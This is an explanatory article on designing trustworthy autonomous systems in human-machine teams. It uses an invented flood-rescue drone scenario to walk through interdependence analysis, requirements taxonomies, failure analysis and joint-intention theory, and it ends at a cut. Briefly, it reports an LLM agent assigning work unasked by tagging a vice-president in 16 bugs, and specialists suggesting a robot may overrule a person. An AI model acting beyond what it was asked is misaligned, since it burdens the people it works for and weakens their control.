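# Engineering trustworthy autonomous systems that work in teams as collaborators or coordinators

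## What a machine team member is, and what trustworthiness means

An autonomous system chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with little or no human supervision. Some are physical machines, like search drones or spacecraft that control their own orientation. Others are purely software, such as LLM agents. In an LLM agent, a large language model chooses actions, calls tools like a calendar or a code repository, and reacts to the results.

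Early industrial robots worked behind fences, and engineers could consider each one separately. Machines now increasingly work among people. Emergency services fly drones over people who are wading, and companies sell LLM agents that operate in a team's chat and edit its documents. Engineers who build such systems have to specify and check both what each machine does and how it interacts with everyone else at work.

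### Tools, collaborators and coordinators

In an invented example, a river has flooded a campsite at night and four people are missing. An incident commander runs the response. A drone operator looks after three search drones with thermal cameras. A coordinating program divides the riverbanks into search areas, assigns one to each drone, and keeps a map of what the drones have covered.

If the operator flies drone 1 by hand, setting every goal and starting every action, the drone is a tool, no matter how advanced its stabilisation is. If the drones fly themselves and fog blocks part of drone 2's strip, drone 2 reports the gap and drone 3 widens its sweep to cover it. Drone 3 is then a collaborator, a team member that shares a task with others and adjusts its actions to theirs. *Unraveling Human-AI Teaming* (2025), a review, describes such agents as doing both task-work and team-work. Here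 the task-work is searching the bank, and the team-work is reporting to the others which part has been searched.

A coordinator is a team member that divides, assigns, sequences or checks the work of others. Developers of LLM agents usually call it an "orchestrator". The coordinating program has this role and does no searching itself. A coordinator can also give work to people, for instance by asking the operator whether a warm spot is a camper or a deer. *Human Tool* (2026) describes an experiment in which the agent planned and sequenced the work and called on people only for things like preferences and subjective judgement. The group that worked this way produced better output with less effort.

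The labels describe roles, and one machine can fill several in a day. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied an LLM agent called Team Agent, which more than 20 teams at a large technology company used over five months. It served as a tool when someone asked it to summarise a chat thread, but it was assigning work, and to the wrong person, when it tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs without being asked.

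### Mixed teams and interdependence

A mixed team has at least one person and at least one autonomous system. The literature also says human-autonomy team, human-robot team or human-AI team. What holds it together is interdependence, meaning the ways in which one member's work needs, or is helped by, what another member does. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, borrow four types of it from the psychology of human teams, and the river shows all four:

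- Pooled: each drone scans its own stretch, and the commander adds up the results.
- Sequential: a drone has to flag a warm spot before the operator can judge it.
- Reciprocal: the operator asks for a lower pass, the drone returns a closer image, the operator asks for another angle.
- Intensive: the water rises, and commander, operator, program and drones rework the search together.

Hughes and Habli then sorted 54 published experiments on human-AI teams. Most paired one person with one machine. The machine advised others in 32 experiments and managed others in two; people managed in 20 and advised in four. None of the teams had pooled interdependence. The review covers only papers up to April 2025 with "human-AI team" in the title or keywords, so it leaves out experiments described in other terms. In this sample, "human-AI teaming" mostly means a machine that gives advice, and very few experiments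 study machines that assign work to people.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is the attitude of the person who relies on a system. Trustworthiness is the degree to which the system deserves that reliance, as shown by evidence. Either can change without the other. An operator may trust a drone whose thermal camera has drifted out of calibration, or may stop trusting a reliable drone after a single false alarm.

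A standard account by Lee and See, summarised in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), ties trust in automation to how well the system seems to work, how it seems to work, and what it seems to be for (its perceived performance, process and purpose). A designer can improve all three impressions without changing the machine. Transparency, for example, can make people accept a machine's advice more often whether or not the advice is correct, according to research reviewed in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026). *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) cites a similar result for explanations, which can increase reliance without making person and machine more accurate together.

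Friendliness is no better as evidence. In *Out of sync* (2026), student teams worked for five weeks with one of two AI agents, a "supportive" one or a "cognitive" one. Students rated the supportive agent as less helpful but used more teammate and peer vocabulary when they reflected on it. The estimate is imprecise (effect size 1.09, confidence interval 0.07 to 2.12), and counting words is a rough way to measure an attitude. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a system works because people call it a teammate. Engineers should aim for calibrated reliance, where people rely on a system when it is likely to be right and not otherwise.

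Trustworthiness combines several properties, five of which recur often. Safety means the system does not cause unacceptable harm, such as a drone coming down on a rescue boat. Reliability means it does its job consistently under the stated conditions. A drone that lands at every gust may be safe, but it is not reliable. Security means outsiders cannot take over the drones or feed false positions into the map. Understandability means the operator can find out what a drone is doing and why in the time available during the rescue. Accountability means somebody can later reconstruct who or what made each decision, and a person or organisation answers for it.

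*Assistant or Actor?* points out that most research on trust concerns systems that recommend or inform. When an agent acts, for example by sending an email or changing a file, the user has to judge both whether the result is correct and whether the agent should have acted at all. A drone that drops a life vest on its own has made a decision that the operator would have made if the drone had only proposed the drop.

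### Why reliable members can make an unreliable team

Suppose each of the six members of the river team does its part correctly 99 per cent of the time, failures are independent, and the search succeeds only if all six succeed. The team then succeeds about 94 per cent of the time (0.99 to the sixth power). This figure is optimistic because it includes only failures within individual members. Misunderstandings can also arise within any of the fifteen pairs of members, and testing each member individually doesn't reveal them.

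In one such failure, drone 2 reaches its battery reserve and flies home, as its specification requires. The program queues the rest of drone 2's strip for drone 3 and colours the strip "assigned" on the map. The commander takes the colour to mean "searched" and sends the boats downstream. This leaves 300 metres of bank unsearched, even though every machine met its specification and the commander interpreted the screen reasonably.

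*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) describes aircraft automation that compensates for ice on a wing without alerting the crew. It works well until it nears the limit of its authority, and then the pilots take over late and unprepared. The researchers also watched an Army exercise in which a critical event appeared correctly on a large shared display, but the brigade commander couldn't tell from the display whether one of his staff had noticed it. To keep the team coordinated, the commander, its most senior member, did an aide's work and telephoned to check.

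Adding machines to a team increases this checking. *Emerging challenges in cognitive ergonomics* describes operators who supervise several loosely coupled pieces of automation and have to monitor them all to make sure they work together productively. Sometimes nobody does this monitoring. One user of Team Agent told Qadri and colleagues about a "bystander effect": the agent reacted to a request for help in the group chat, teammates assumed that someone was dealing with it, and the person who had asked got no help.

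### The ten challenges

Klein and colleagues wrote their list of ten challenges to prevent breakdowns like these. They begin with human teams, whose members enter what the article calls a Basic Compact, an often tacit agreement to pursue shared goals, repair misunderstandings, and signal before dropping out. Team members also have to be predictable, open to direction from one another, and able to maintain common ground, which is the knowledge they share and know they share.

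The first challenge is for a machine to honour the compact. For an engineer, this means at minimum that a component must report its own failure, ideally before it happens. Researchers on multi-agent systems formalise this duty in the joint commitment, which combines a shared goal with a duty to tell the others when the goal is reached, impossible or no longer relevant.

The third and fourth challenges are predictability and directability. A machine becomes less predictable to its users the more it adapts to them. *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) had already argued that designers must build in observability and directability from the beginning. For directability, Klein and colleagues recommend policies, which are rules that limit a machine's behaviour and that people can change while it runs, without touching its code. An example would be "No drone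 below 30 metres over the boats".

Several challenges concern signals. A machine has to model what its teammates intend (challenge two), reveal its own status and intentions (five), interpret its teammates' signals (six) and help manage attention (nine). Some airline pilots on the most automated flight decks have wondered what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next, because the fifth challenge was not met. The usual remedy is an alarm that goes off at a fixed threshold. In practice, according to the article, such alarms tend to go off either too late or too early, in which case they also go off too often.

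Challenges seven and eight are to negotiate goals and to keep plans open to revision. A planner that turns a fixed set of goals into a complete plan would work badly on the river, because the commander may later decide to trade thoroughness for speed. The tenth challenge, to limit the effort of coordination, conflicts with the fifth, because every status report takes a few seconds of the operator's attention. Nobody can therefore maximise all ten at once.

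"Ten Challenges for Making Automation a 'Team Player' in Joint Human-Agent Activity" (2004) judged that no automation "today or on the horizon" could enter fully into a Basic Compact. Part of its reasoning was that few agents could read a teammate's signals with any real understanding. That part is now dated, because LLM agents handle ordinary language, but Team Agent still misread its teammates' signals. It treated every file in a shared folder as equally current, turned loose brainstorming into documents that nobody opened, and took a sarcastic joke for misconduct. The evidence comes from 17 interviews about one deliberately proactive agent, so it gives no rate of failure, but it suggests that fluent language alone does not meet challenge six, which is to interpret teammates' signals of status and intention.

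### The dispute over "teammate"

The 2004 article put "team player" in quotation marks in its title, and people have argued about the metaphor since. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (McCarthy, 2024) reviews the dispute. By the demanding standard of Groom and Nass (2007), a teammate must share mental models and a common goal, put the group's needs before its own, see interdependence as a good thing, know and fulfil its role, and take part in mutual trust. They argued that robots lack the mental models and self-awareness for this, and that calling them teammates raises expectations they will not meet.

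The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects mainly to the metaphor's effect on designers. He thinks it tempts them to imitate people instead of exploiting what computers do distinctively well, and that it blurs responsibility. He would rather they think of "powerful tool-like appliances and tele-operated devices" (quoted in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, 2026). *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) lists his four replacement metaphors: supertools, tele-bots, active appliances and control centers. On the river, this would mean a control center where the operator previews, selects and starts a search plan, then manages its execution.

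Practitioners also worry about responsibility. *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Flechais, 2026) reports interviews with 33 designers and developers at three large technology companies. The interviewees could say who owned the outcome when they treated a language model as a tool, but they struggled to do so when they treated it as a teammate, and some teams delayed or dropped systems that worked. They liked the teammate framing for brainstorming, as long as a person owned the final judgement. One engineer said the breakthrough came from making the role clearer rather than making the model better.

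Defenders of teaming research answer that Shneiderman confuses a teammate of humans with a human teammate. Search dogs work in teams with people, and nobody expects them to act like humans. The defenders add, in McCarthy's account, that the tool camp's favourite examples, digital cameras and GPS devices, are too simple to test the idea. Their best argument is that the design problem is the same whether a machine is called a teammate or an appliance. Drone 3 still has to cover the gap that drone 2 left, and the operator has to see that it did. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* reports that work on interdependence translates this problem into three requirements: people have to be able to see what the machine is doing, foresee what it will do next, and redirect it. Shneiderman could accept all three. *A Beautiful Mind* (2025) combines the two positions by treating interdependence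 as the way to reach his goal of high human and high machine control together.

The camps agree more about the engineering than their vocabulary suggests. They differ more over how a machine should present itself, and the critics have a point there. When Team Agent privately objected to a public rebuke, one user concluded, "It has a feeling." McCarthy answers that people attribute minds to machines with little or no prompting, so designers may as well plan for it. But designers can plan for this tendency without encouraging it. The term "team member" is safest when it describes only the machine's position in the work, meaning that others depend on what it does. The term does not imply loyalty, and a machine in that position still cannot take the blame.

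Nobody has yet settled when a machine counts as a team member. Qadri and colleagues find both "tool" and "teammate" inadequate for an agent that takes the initiative, and propose treating it as a new kind of organisational actor. The European aviation regulator, EASA, classifies AI into levels that separate assistance from teaming. Hughes and Habli calculate that 25 of their 54 experiments would be excluded if a team required a machine with unique abilities that people perceive as a teammate. The boundary matters because safety analyses, regulations and liability rules all have to state what they cover. There is a similar gap in testing, where *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) divides autonomy into sensing and perception, reasoning and acting, and collaboration and interaction. It takes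 a spacecraft controller from simulation to orbit, but verifies only reasoning and acting, and leaves collaboration to future work.

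## Setting requirements for teamwork and finding where it can fail

Checking whether a drone and its operator work well together requires a written definition of working well. Requirements for a single machine are easy to imagine, such as that a drone must stay airborne for 25 minutes or that its camera must detect a person-sized heat source from 60 metres up. The river team left 300 metres of bank unsearched because its specifications lacked a requirement about the map, for instance that a strip may be coloured as "searched" only after a drone has scanned it.

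A requirement like that is easy to miss because it belongs to neither the drone nor the screen, so engineers have to look for it deliberately. They can start with a task and work out who depends on whom, or start with an exchange between person and machine and work out how it could go wrong.

### Interdependence analysis

Designers of mixed teams usually split the work into tasks and assign each one to a person or a machine. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) object in *Coactive Design* that this leaves out coordination. For example, assigning the operator to judge the warm spot does not specify how the image reaches her or how her answer changes what the drone does. Their alternative, coactive design, starts with these links between people and machines.

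Its central term is capacity, meaning the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources that a member needs to do an activity competently alone. A member who lacks some of this depends on others. Interdependence is hard when the work cannot go ahead without help, and soft when it could go ahead but goes better with help. If a drone cannot tell a camper from a deer, its need for the operator's judgement is hard. If drone 1 warns the others that fog is coming up the valley, the interdependence is soft. Johnson and colleagues suspect that great teams differ from good ones mainly in how they handle soft interdependence, but they offer this as an observation and did not measure it.

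Designers carry out the analysis in a table, where they list the subtasks and the capacities each one requires. They then list the alternatives, naming in each a member who performs the subtask and others who support it, and colour every cell. For a performer, green means able to do the subtask, yellow means less than fully reliable, orange means some capacity but not enough, and red means no capacity. For a supporter, green means that its help makes the work more efficient, yellow that its help makes the work more reliable, orange that its help is indispensable, and red that it cannot help.

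For the subtask of confirming a person in the water, the river team's table might look like this:

| Step | Drone 2 performs | Operator supports | Operator performs | Drone 2 supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice a warm spot | Yellow: misses people under branches | Yellow: passes on where a caller last saw someone | Orange: cannot watch three videos at once | Orange: has to pick out the moments worth a look |
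| Fly lower for a second image | Green | Red | Yellow: makes mistakes in gusts | Yellow: warns of cables |
| Judge whether it is a person | Orange: cannot tell a camper from a deer well enough to send a boat | Orange: has to make the judgement | Yellow: sometimes wrong on a blurred image | Yellow: supplies another angle |
| Follow the person downstream | Yellow: loses people behind debris | Yellow: marks the person again on the video | Orange: cannot track and fly at the same time | Orange: has to keep the camera on the spot |

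The operator's hint in the top row has a counterpart in DroneResponse, a research system for emergency missions with several drones. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (2020) uses a river search as one of its cases for this system. According to *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (2022), a person can tell the system that the victim wears a red sweater, or that witnesses saw someone in a certain part of the search area.

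Designers next choose which relationships to support. Suppose they let drone 2 notice, approach and follow, and give the judgement to the operator. From this choice they derive what the members have to be able to see, foresee and redirect in one another's work:

- Observability: the operator has to see the thermal image together with its position and its age.
- Predictability: the drone has to request a judgement every time before the map shows a confirmed person, and it has to stay over the spot while it waits.
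- Directability: the operator needs the answers "person", "not a person" and "look again", and each has to change the drone's next action.

Johnson and colleagues illustrate this derivation with a robot that Terry Fong built for his thesis in 2001. The robot could avoid obstacles but could not reliably judge whether it could drive through them, so it sent a picture to a handheld computer with a yes-or-no question. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself. That default suits a robot in front of tall grass, but on the river it could send a boat after a deer or abandon a swimmer, so the designers need another rule. After 30 seconds without an answer, the coordinating program passes the question to the commander and the spot stays "unconfirmed".

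The new rule creates a new dependency, now on the commander's attention. Johnson and colleagues describe the same cascade with a guide dog. A blind person depends on the dog to navigate, and once the two walk together, the person also needs a way to tell the dog where to go. Designers therefore have to revise the table each time they add a mechanism. They should stop adding mechanisms once there is enough observability, predictability and directability for the chosen relationships, because more than that just fills the operator's screen.

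The best-documented trial of coactive design was a 2013 competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Twenty-six teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot over a connection with a delay of at least half a second. The robot had to cross rough ground, drive a car, and attach a hose to a tap. The team that used coactive design won with 52 of 60 possible points, and the runner-up had 39. The win does not show how much the method helped, because the teams also differed in people and software, and the winners were reporting on their own method.

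One episode from the competition is more informative because it compares versions of the same function. The team tried to automate grasping and lifting the hose by recording a successful sequence and playing it back. The interdependence table had already shown that the robot could not verify its own grasp, and the playback left the operator no chance to check it. After many failures, the team let the operator preview each step, and later also change, repeat or skip it. In the competition's five hose runs, the operator used 50 such scripts. Half ran without intervention, and eight failed, but the operator recovered each time. The team had also kept a clumsy way of moving the robot's arm joint by joint. It accounted for only 1 per cent of the arm commands, but three of the five runs would have failed without it.

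Robotics researchers still use the method. *Authoring and Operating Humanoid Behaviors On the Fly using Coactive Design Principles* (2023) uses a colour-coded chart of a robot and an operator opening a door to find the weakest parts of the system. The thesis *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) bases its interfaces for expert operators on the same principles.

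### A checklist from 361 requirements

An interdependence table contains only what its makers thought of. To draw on a wider range of sources, Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) collected existing requirements in *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*. From 72 candidate documents they kept 14, including human-factors standards from NASA and the US aviation regulator, safety standards for industrial robots, and research papers. Two researchers independently extracted the requirements that concern people and robots working together, and arrived at 361. They started with the NASA standard's categories and changed them until every requirement fit. The resulting taxonomy has six categories and 21 subcategories, seven of which have no counterpart in the NASA standard.

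| Category | Requirements | Example, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Information sharing and awareness | 56 | The robot notifies the operator when a safety-critical operation changes mode. |
| Control and coordination | 59 | The system shows whether a person or the machine is expected to do a given operation at a given time. |
| Communication and decision support | 100 | A decision aid alerts the operator when a problem is beyond its capability. |
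| Safety and risk mitigation | 61 | Beyond its safety threshold, the robot takes protective action or requests that the operator take control. |
| Team performance monitoring | 9 | The machine monitors the actions and performance of its human teammates. |
| Team capabilities and authority | 76 | Automation gives the most help when the user's workload is highest. |

Decision support is meant to influence a choice, as in "send drone 3 to relieve drone 2", whereas "drone 2 has 40 per cent battery" is information. Control and coordination covers who is in charge at a given moment. Team capabilities and authority covers what the design fixes in advance, such as a sensor's accuracy and a person's authority to override the machine at any time.

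Mavridou and colleagues also labelled each subcategory as human-led, robot-led or shared, and a subcategory can have more than one label. Configuring the robot and restarting it after a failure are human-led. Reporting status, explaining recommendations and entering a safe mode are robot-led. Dividing responsibilities can be any of the three. A single failure can involve all three kinds of task. The robot detects the fault and makes itself safe, a person usually chooses the response, and both carry it out. For the person to choose well, the robot has to report the type and severity of the fault, so a message that says only "drone error" is not enough. Engineers should work from the subcategories because the label for a whole category can leave out a label that one of its subcategories has. For example, information sharing does not count as human-led, although one of its subcategories does.

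Five specialists from universities, robotics companies and a space agency reviewed the taxonomy. They found it coherent and useful for drawing out requirements, but they questioned the material's assumption that control flows from person to robot. Under time pressure, they said, a robot may have to guide a person or even temporarily overrule one. They also pointed out that information can change category during a mission. For example, the battery reading stops being background knowledge when drone 2 becomes the only machine that can see a swimmer.

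As a further check, the researchers collected 448 requirements from 19 other sources in six fields and tried to sort them. They could place 412 (92 per cent) in the existing subcategories. Each of the other 36 fitted one of the six broad categories but none of its subcategories. Some concerned monitoring the robot's own performance, which had not appeared among the first 361. The exercise shows that the categories cover most of the requirements people write down, but it would take a trial with engineers to find out whether using the categories helps them write better specifications.

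The most useful result is the gaps in the requirements. Of the 448 requirements, four concerned overriding or shutting down the robot, three concerned starting or restarting it, and one concerned recovery from failure. None required a decision aid to indicate when it could not handle a problem. A team most needs to know who does what in these situations. Both collections also included little on monitoring people, which all five specialists called essential but hard, because a machine can measure how fast someone moves much more easily than what they have understood.

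The emergency response column has worrying gaps for the river team. Nearly half of its 61 requirements describe capabilities and authority, and only three concern communication and decision support. None cover mode changes, explanations of recommendations, overrides, recovery from failure or the operator's condition. The 61 requirements come from only four sources, so they are weak evidence of what rescue services' internal documents contain. Mavridou and colleagues warn that they used English-language sources and mostly Western standards. They also excluded work that deals only with shared goals and joint intentions among software agents, which probably helps explain why only 5 requirements in one collection and 8 in the other concern coordination among several agents. The taxonomy is therefore a better checklist for the operator and her drones than for the coordinating program and its drones.

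### Searching each exchange for failures

The river team can use a checklist to remember to require a "person found" alert, but they still have to work out how that alert could mislead someone. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a method for finding such problems during design. ("Left shifting" means moving tests and analysis earlier in a project.) The method builds on a 2022 diagram by LaMonica and colleagues, in which the person and the machine each have a loop of observing the situation, orienting themselves by interpreting it, deciding, and acting, often at very different speeds.

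Analysts draw these activities in parallel lanes and mark every arrow that crosses from one lane to the other. At each crossing, one team member has to observe what another has produced. The analysts ask general questions about how this could fail, restate each possible failure in terms of the specific application, and then trace its causes and effects.

One question concerns the person: does the operator intend to use the output as the designer meant it? She may instead misuse it, abuse it or ignore it. Six more concern the output of the machine, and they translate easily to a drone that reports people in the water:

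- Accuracy: how likely is an acceptable report?
- Bias: do the bad reports have a pattern, for instance that the drone mostly misses children?
- Variability: does the same image, presented twice, produce the same report?
- Stability: can a tiny change in the image reverse the report?
- Uncertainty: does the drone take account of doubtful measurements, and does it report how confident it is?
- Robustness: near the edge of the operational design domain (the stated conditions under which the drone is designed to work), does it get gradually worse or suddenly fail?

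Larwood and colleagues work through an example set at an invented airport, where an AI system recommends changes to the runway schedule. They took the idea from a real incident in December 2023, when an aircraft's crew declared a fuel emergency and a busy controller missed a chance to land it earlier. In the example, an aircraft requests an unplanned landing. The controller and the AI system both assess the traffic and work out where to fit the aircraft in, and the controller then chooses between her own plan and the system's.

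The analysts mark the arrow where the machine's decision becomes something the controller observes, and they identify three possible failures there. The recommended sequence may keep changing, the controller may not understand it, or she may need too long to understand it. Tracing the second failure backwards, they find two possible causes. The data may come from the edge of the operational design domain, where the system performs worse, or the system may rearrange the whole sequence after a small change in its input. Tracing the same failure forwards, they find that the controller loses the time the system was supposed to save. If this happens repeatedly, she may stop looking at the recommendations or accept them without understanding them.

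Each cause or effect suggests a remedy. The system could warn the controller when it nears the limits of the conditions it was designed for, although Larwood and colleagues concede that this may be hard to detect. Training could help controllers judge when to rely on the system, and supervisors could watch for unusual patterns of acceptance. Designers can also stop a failure from spreading. For example, if a drone's confidence that it has found a person fluctuates around 50 per cent, a single threshold at that level makes the marker on the map flicker. Setting a higher threshold for showing the marker than for removing it keeps the marker steady.

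The airport example illustrates the method but does not validate it. Larwood and colleagues did not apply the method to a working system or compare its results with what other analysts would have found, and they give no way of ranking failures by probability or severity. The main failure in the example, a recommendation that the controller cannot understand in time, is not among the six machine questions. Larwood and colleagues say that the list is incomplete, but an analyst who followed it mechanically could miss this failure.

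Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is more established and covers more of the organisation. Analysts diagram everyone and everything that exercises control, the processes they control, and the feedback they receive. For each control action, they consider what happens if it is missing, is given when it should not be, comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or lasts too long or stops too soon. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) describes extending the technique to a human operator, whose errors analysts trace to late or unclear feedback, a misunderstanding of how the system behaves, or faulty instructions. According to *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023), STPA also exposes conflicts between controllers, which can cause an accident even when no component has failed. Larwood and colleagues cover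 machine-learning output in more detail with their six questions. They present their method as an addition to established safety engineering, which seems the right way to use it.

### From a hazard to a requirement

*Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* describes a conflict of this sort. A DroneResponse drone can deliver a flotation device to a person in the water, but if a boat crew is about to pull that person out, the drop may get in the crew's way and endanger them, even though the drone and the crew are each doing the right thing.

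In the river team, the risky point is when the message "ready to drop" passes from the drone to the operator's screen. The drone may have relied on an old boat position because the boat's radio link failed behind a bend. The operator may take "ready" to mean that no boat is near, when the designer meant only that the drone is above the target. If she then approves the drop, the device lands in front of the boat.

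"The drone shall not interfere with boat rescues" describes the right goal, but no tester could say whether a drone had met it. A precise requirement needs numbers, and the numbers need reasons. Suppose that the device must land at least 30 metres from any boat, that the boats travel at no more than 8 metres per second, that a reported position may be up to 5 seconds old, and that the device takes up to 3 seconds to fall. By the time it lands, a boat may be 8 × (5 + 3) = 64 metres from where the report placed it. The reported distance must therefore be at least 30 + 64 = 94 metres, which the engineers round up to 100. (A real calculation would also include the error of the positioning system.) The requirement then reads:

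> A drone shall release a flotation device only if the operator approved that release within the previous 10 seconds, and every rescue boat has reported a position that is no more than 5 seconds old and at least 100 metres from the drop point. Otherwise the drone shall keep the device and show the operator within 1 second which condition failed.

A tester can now try an approval that is 11 seconds old, a position that is 6 seconds old and a boat at 99 metres, and the drone should keep the device each time. A fourth test must meet all the conditions and check that the drone drops the device, because a drone that never dropped anything would pass the other three. Such tests are a form of verification, as are mathematical proofs that a design meets a requirement.

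Under this requirement, the drone will not help a drowning person if a boat is 60 metres away, even if the boat is stuck behind a fallen tree. The engineers could let the commander override the distance rule, but the override would be another crossing between the lanes, and they would have to ask the failure questions about it too.

### What is hard to specify

*On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022), a research roadmap that grew out of a 2021 UK workshop, includes conflicts between good aims among its ten problems. Its example is a self-driving car in a market square full of pedestrians. Waiting until the square is clear is safest but may take all afternoon, whereas a human driver would creep forward. No written standard specifies how much creeping is acceptable. The roadmap reports no experiments and deliberately leaves the formal notation of such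 requirements for later, so it is more useful for finding where specification fails than for fixing it.

This difficulty is greater for ethical rules. Abeywickrama and colleagues want designers of emergency systems to include social, legal, ethical, empathic and cultural rules from the start, and they note that emergencies involve exceptions to ordinary rules. For example, using a thermal camera to look into tents is an intrusion on a normal night but may be a duty during a flood. If two people are in the water and there is only one flotation device, engineers can't work out by analysis who should get priority. Someone with the authority to decide has to set the priority before engineers can write it down. Mavridou and colleagues found no case studies that contained ethical requirements.

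Specifications also leave out what people take for granted. The roadmap describes a warehouse robot whose specification required it never to hit a wall. Software meant to generate a controller from this specification reported that no controller could satisfy it. Nobody had stated that walls do not move, and a moving wall could hit the robot. The rule about the flotation device has a similar gap. A person would take "every rescue boat" to include a volunteer in a kayak, but the kayak reports no position.

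Adaptation also undermines the specification. Abeywickrama and colleagues point out that the usual engineering process assumes the requirements are complete and fixed before the system goes into use. If the drones learn during the night what people in this river look like, the afternoon's tests were run on a system that has since changed. The roadmap calls for standards that allow certification to continue while a system runs. People change too. The 10-second limit on an approval depends on the operator reading the screen promptly, which she may not do by four in the morning.

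The least settled question is what to do when the team changes. An interdependence table describes particular members with particular capacities. When a second operator arrives, or a neighbouring fire service replaces drone 1 with a different model, some of the table's colours become wrong, and the requirements that engineers derived from them may be wrong too. The survey *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) found that studies of interdependence rely on fixed boundaries between tasks and often overlook how teams evolve.

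A running team could perhaps track its dependencies from a log of its actions. *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) gives a definition that a program can check. Two actions by different members are interdependent if everything that the earlier action makes true is a precondition of the later one (add(*a*) ⊆ pre(*b*)). For example, a drone's photograph and an operator's judgment are interdependent if the photograph makes available an image that the operator needs in order to judge. The definition excludes exchanges that go in a circle or contribute nothing to the goal, so that only useful cooperation counts. But it requires a formal description of every action, and it misses most soft interdependence, such as a warning about fog, which is not a precondition of any action. It also shows only which dependencies the team has already used. Before the first warm spot appears, the operator and the new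 drone need to know which of the old requirements still hold, and engineers do not yet have an established way to tell them.

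## How team members keep goals, plans and information aligned

A team that starts the night with good requirements can still be out of alignment an hour later, because its members learn different things at different times. For example, Drone 2 runs into fog, and the commander hears that one of the missing campers has walked to a farmhouse. If they don't share this news, some members keep working towards a goal that others have already dropped.

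### Joint intentions

*Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) compares ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in traffic act at the same time and follow signs and rules that coordinate them, but this is not teamwork. Drivers in a convoy have decided to do something together, and the theory of joint intentions is an attempt to state what that decision adds.

Teamwork requires more than each member intending to do their part and knowing that the others intend to do theirs. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) imagines one driver leading another home until the second knows the way. If the leader realises that he doesn't know where the follower lives, he can no longer intend to lead him there, and nothing in their individual intentions stops him from speeding off. The convoy can also break up when both drivers mean well. If the follower pulls over with engine trouble, the leader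 may conclude that the follower now knows the way, and drive on.

In the formal theory, a person is committed to a goal *p* if she believes that *p* is not yet true, wants it to become true, and goes on wanting it until she believes that *p* is true, that it can never be true, or that her reason for wanting it, *q*, no longer holds. This definition cannot be extended to a pair simply by replacing belief with mutual belief, where both believe something, both believe that both believe it, and so on. If one of them privately discovers that *p* is impossible, she has to give up the goal, but the extended definition requires the pair to keep it until they mutually believe that it is impossible.

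Levesque and colleagues solve this with a "weak goal". A member has *p* as a weak goal if one of these holds:

- she does not believe that *p* is true yet, and wants it to become true;
- she believes that *p* is true, and wants the team to believe it mutually;
- she believes that *p* can never be true, and wants the team to believe that mutually.

With MB for mutual belief, MG for a mutual goal and WMG for the mutual belief that each member has the weak goal, a joint commitment is:

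> MB(not *p*) and MG(*p*) and, until MB(*p*) or MB(never *p*) or MB(not *q*), WMG(*p*)

The duty to inform follows from the last part. If drone 2 finds that it cannot search its strip, it may stop searching, but it still has the weak goal, which it can now satisfy only by making sure the others know. In the 1990 definition, this duty applies when a member privately concludes that the goal has been achieved or is impossible. Later versions add the case where the goal has become irrelevant.

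It also follows that a member may not drop the goal merely because she suspects that the others have. Levesque and colleagues argue that she should persist because her partner is committed to telling her if she is wasting her time, and because the project would collapse if everyone quit at the first suspicion. Drone 3 would therefore keep searching during a radio silence.

That is sensible for ten minutes but not for three hours. The theory assumes that the team can always reach mutual belief eventually, but it can't while a hill blocks the radio. Levesque and colleagues suggest a solution in a footnote, which is to include an expiry date in the condition *q*. Engineers should probably set one for every commitment in a field team.

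### SharedPlans

A joint commitment to find four campers does not specify how to find them. *Collaborative Plans for Complex Group Action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) addresses this with its theory of SharedPlans. In its main example, Kate and Dan make dinner. Kate makes the appetizer, Dan makes lasagna, and they make the dessert together. Each needs a plan for their own dish and both need a shared plan for the dessert, but Kate does not have to know Dan's lasagna recipe.

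A "recipe" here is a set of actions that, under certain constraints, together amount to doing the whole task. A group has a collaborative plan when its members mutually believe in a recipe, each intends that the group carry it out, each intends that the others succeed in their parts, and those parts have individual or shared plans. The theory distinguishes intending *to* do something from intending *that* something happen. Kate intends to make the appetizer and intends that Dan succeed with the lasagna, so she has to avoid using a pan when he needs it. Likewise, drone 1 should leave the only charging pad free when drone 2 is due to land.

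Any of these components may be incomplete. The group may know only part of the recipe, or may not have decided who does what. Someone who has just bought a bicycle in a box may know only that there are instructions inside, and Grosz and Kraus count this as having a partial plan. Their definition describes the plan at a single moment. The plan becomes more complete as the members decide things and less complete when something fails. At one in the morning, the river team's plan might be to search both banks and then the island, with nobody assigned to the island. A program that stores the plan in this form can list what is missing. The group also needs a procedure for filling the gap, such as an auction among the drones, but the theory does not prescribe one.

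The theories also differ on why members communicate. In joint intentions theory, the duty to report is part of the joint intention. In SharedPlans, a drone reports that the bank is clear because it intends that the boats move on, and they cannot do so until they know. The SharedPlans approach requires more reasoning, but it explains what the message should contain, such as which part of the bank is clear. It gives members more freedom, but one that abandons the whole plan has no automatic duty to tell anyone, so the stricter joint intentions rule is safer for a rescue.

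### Commitments inside a program

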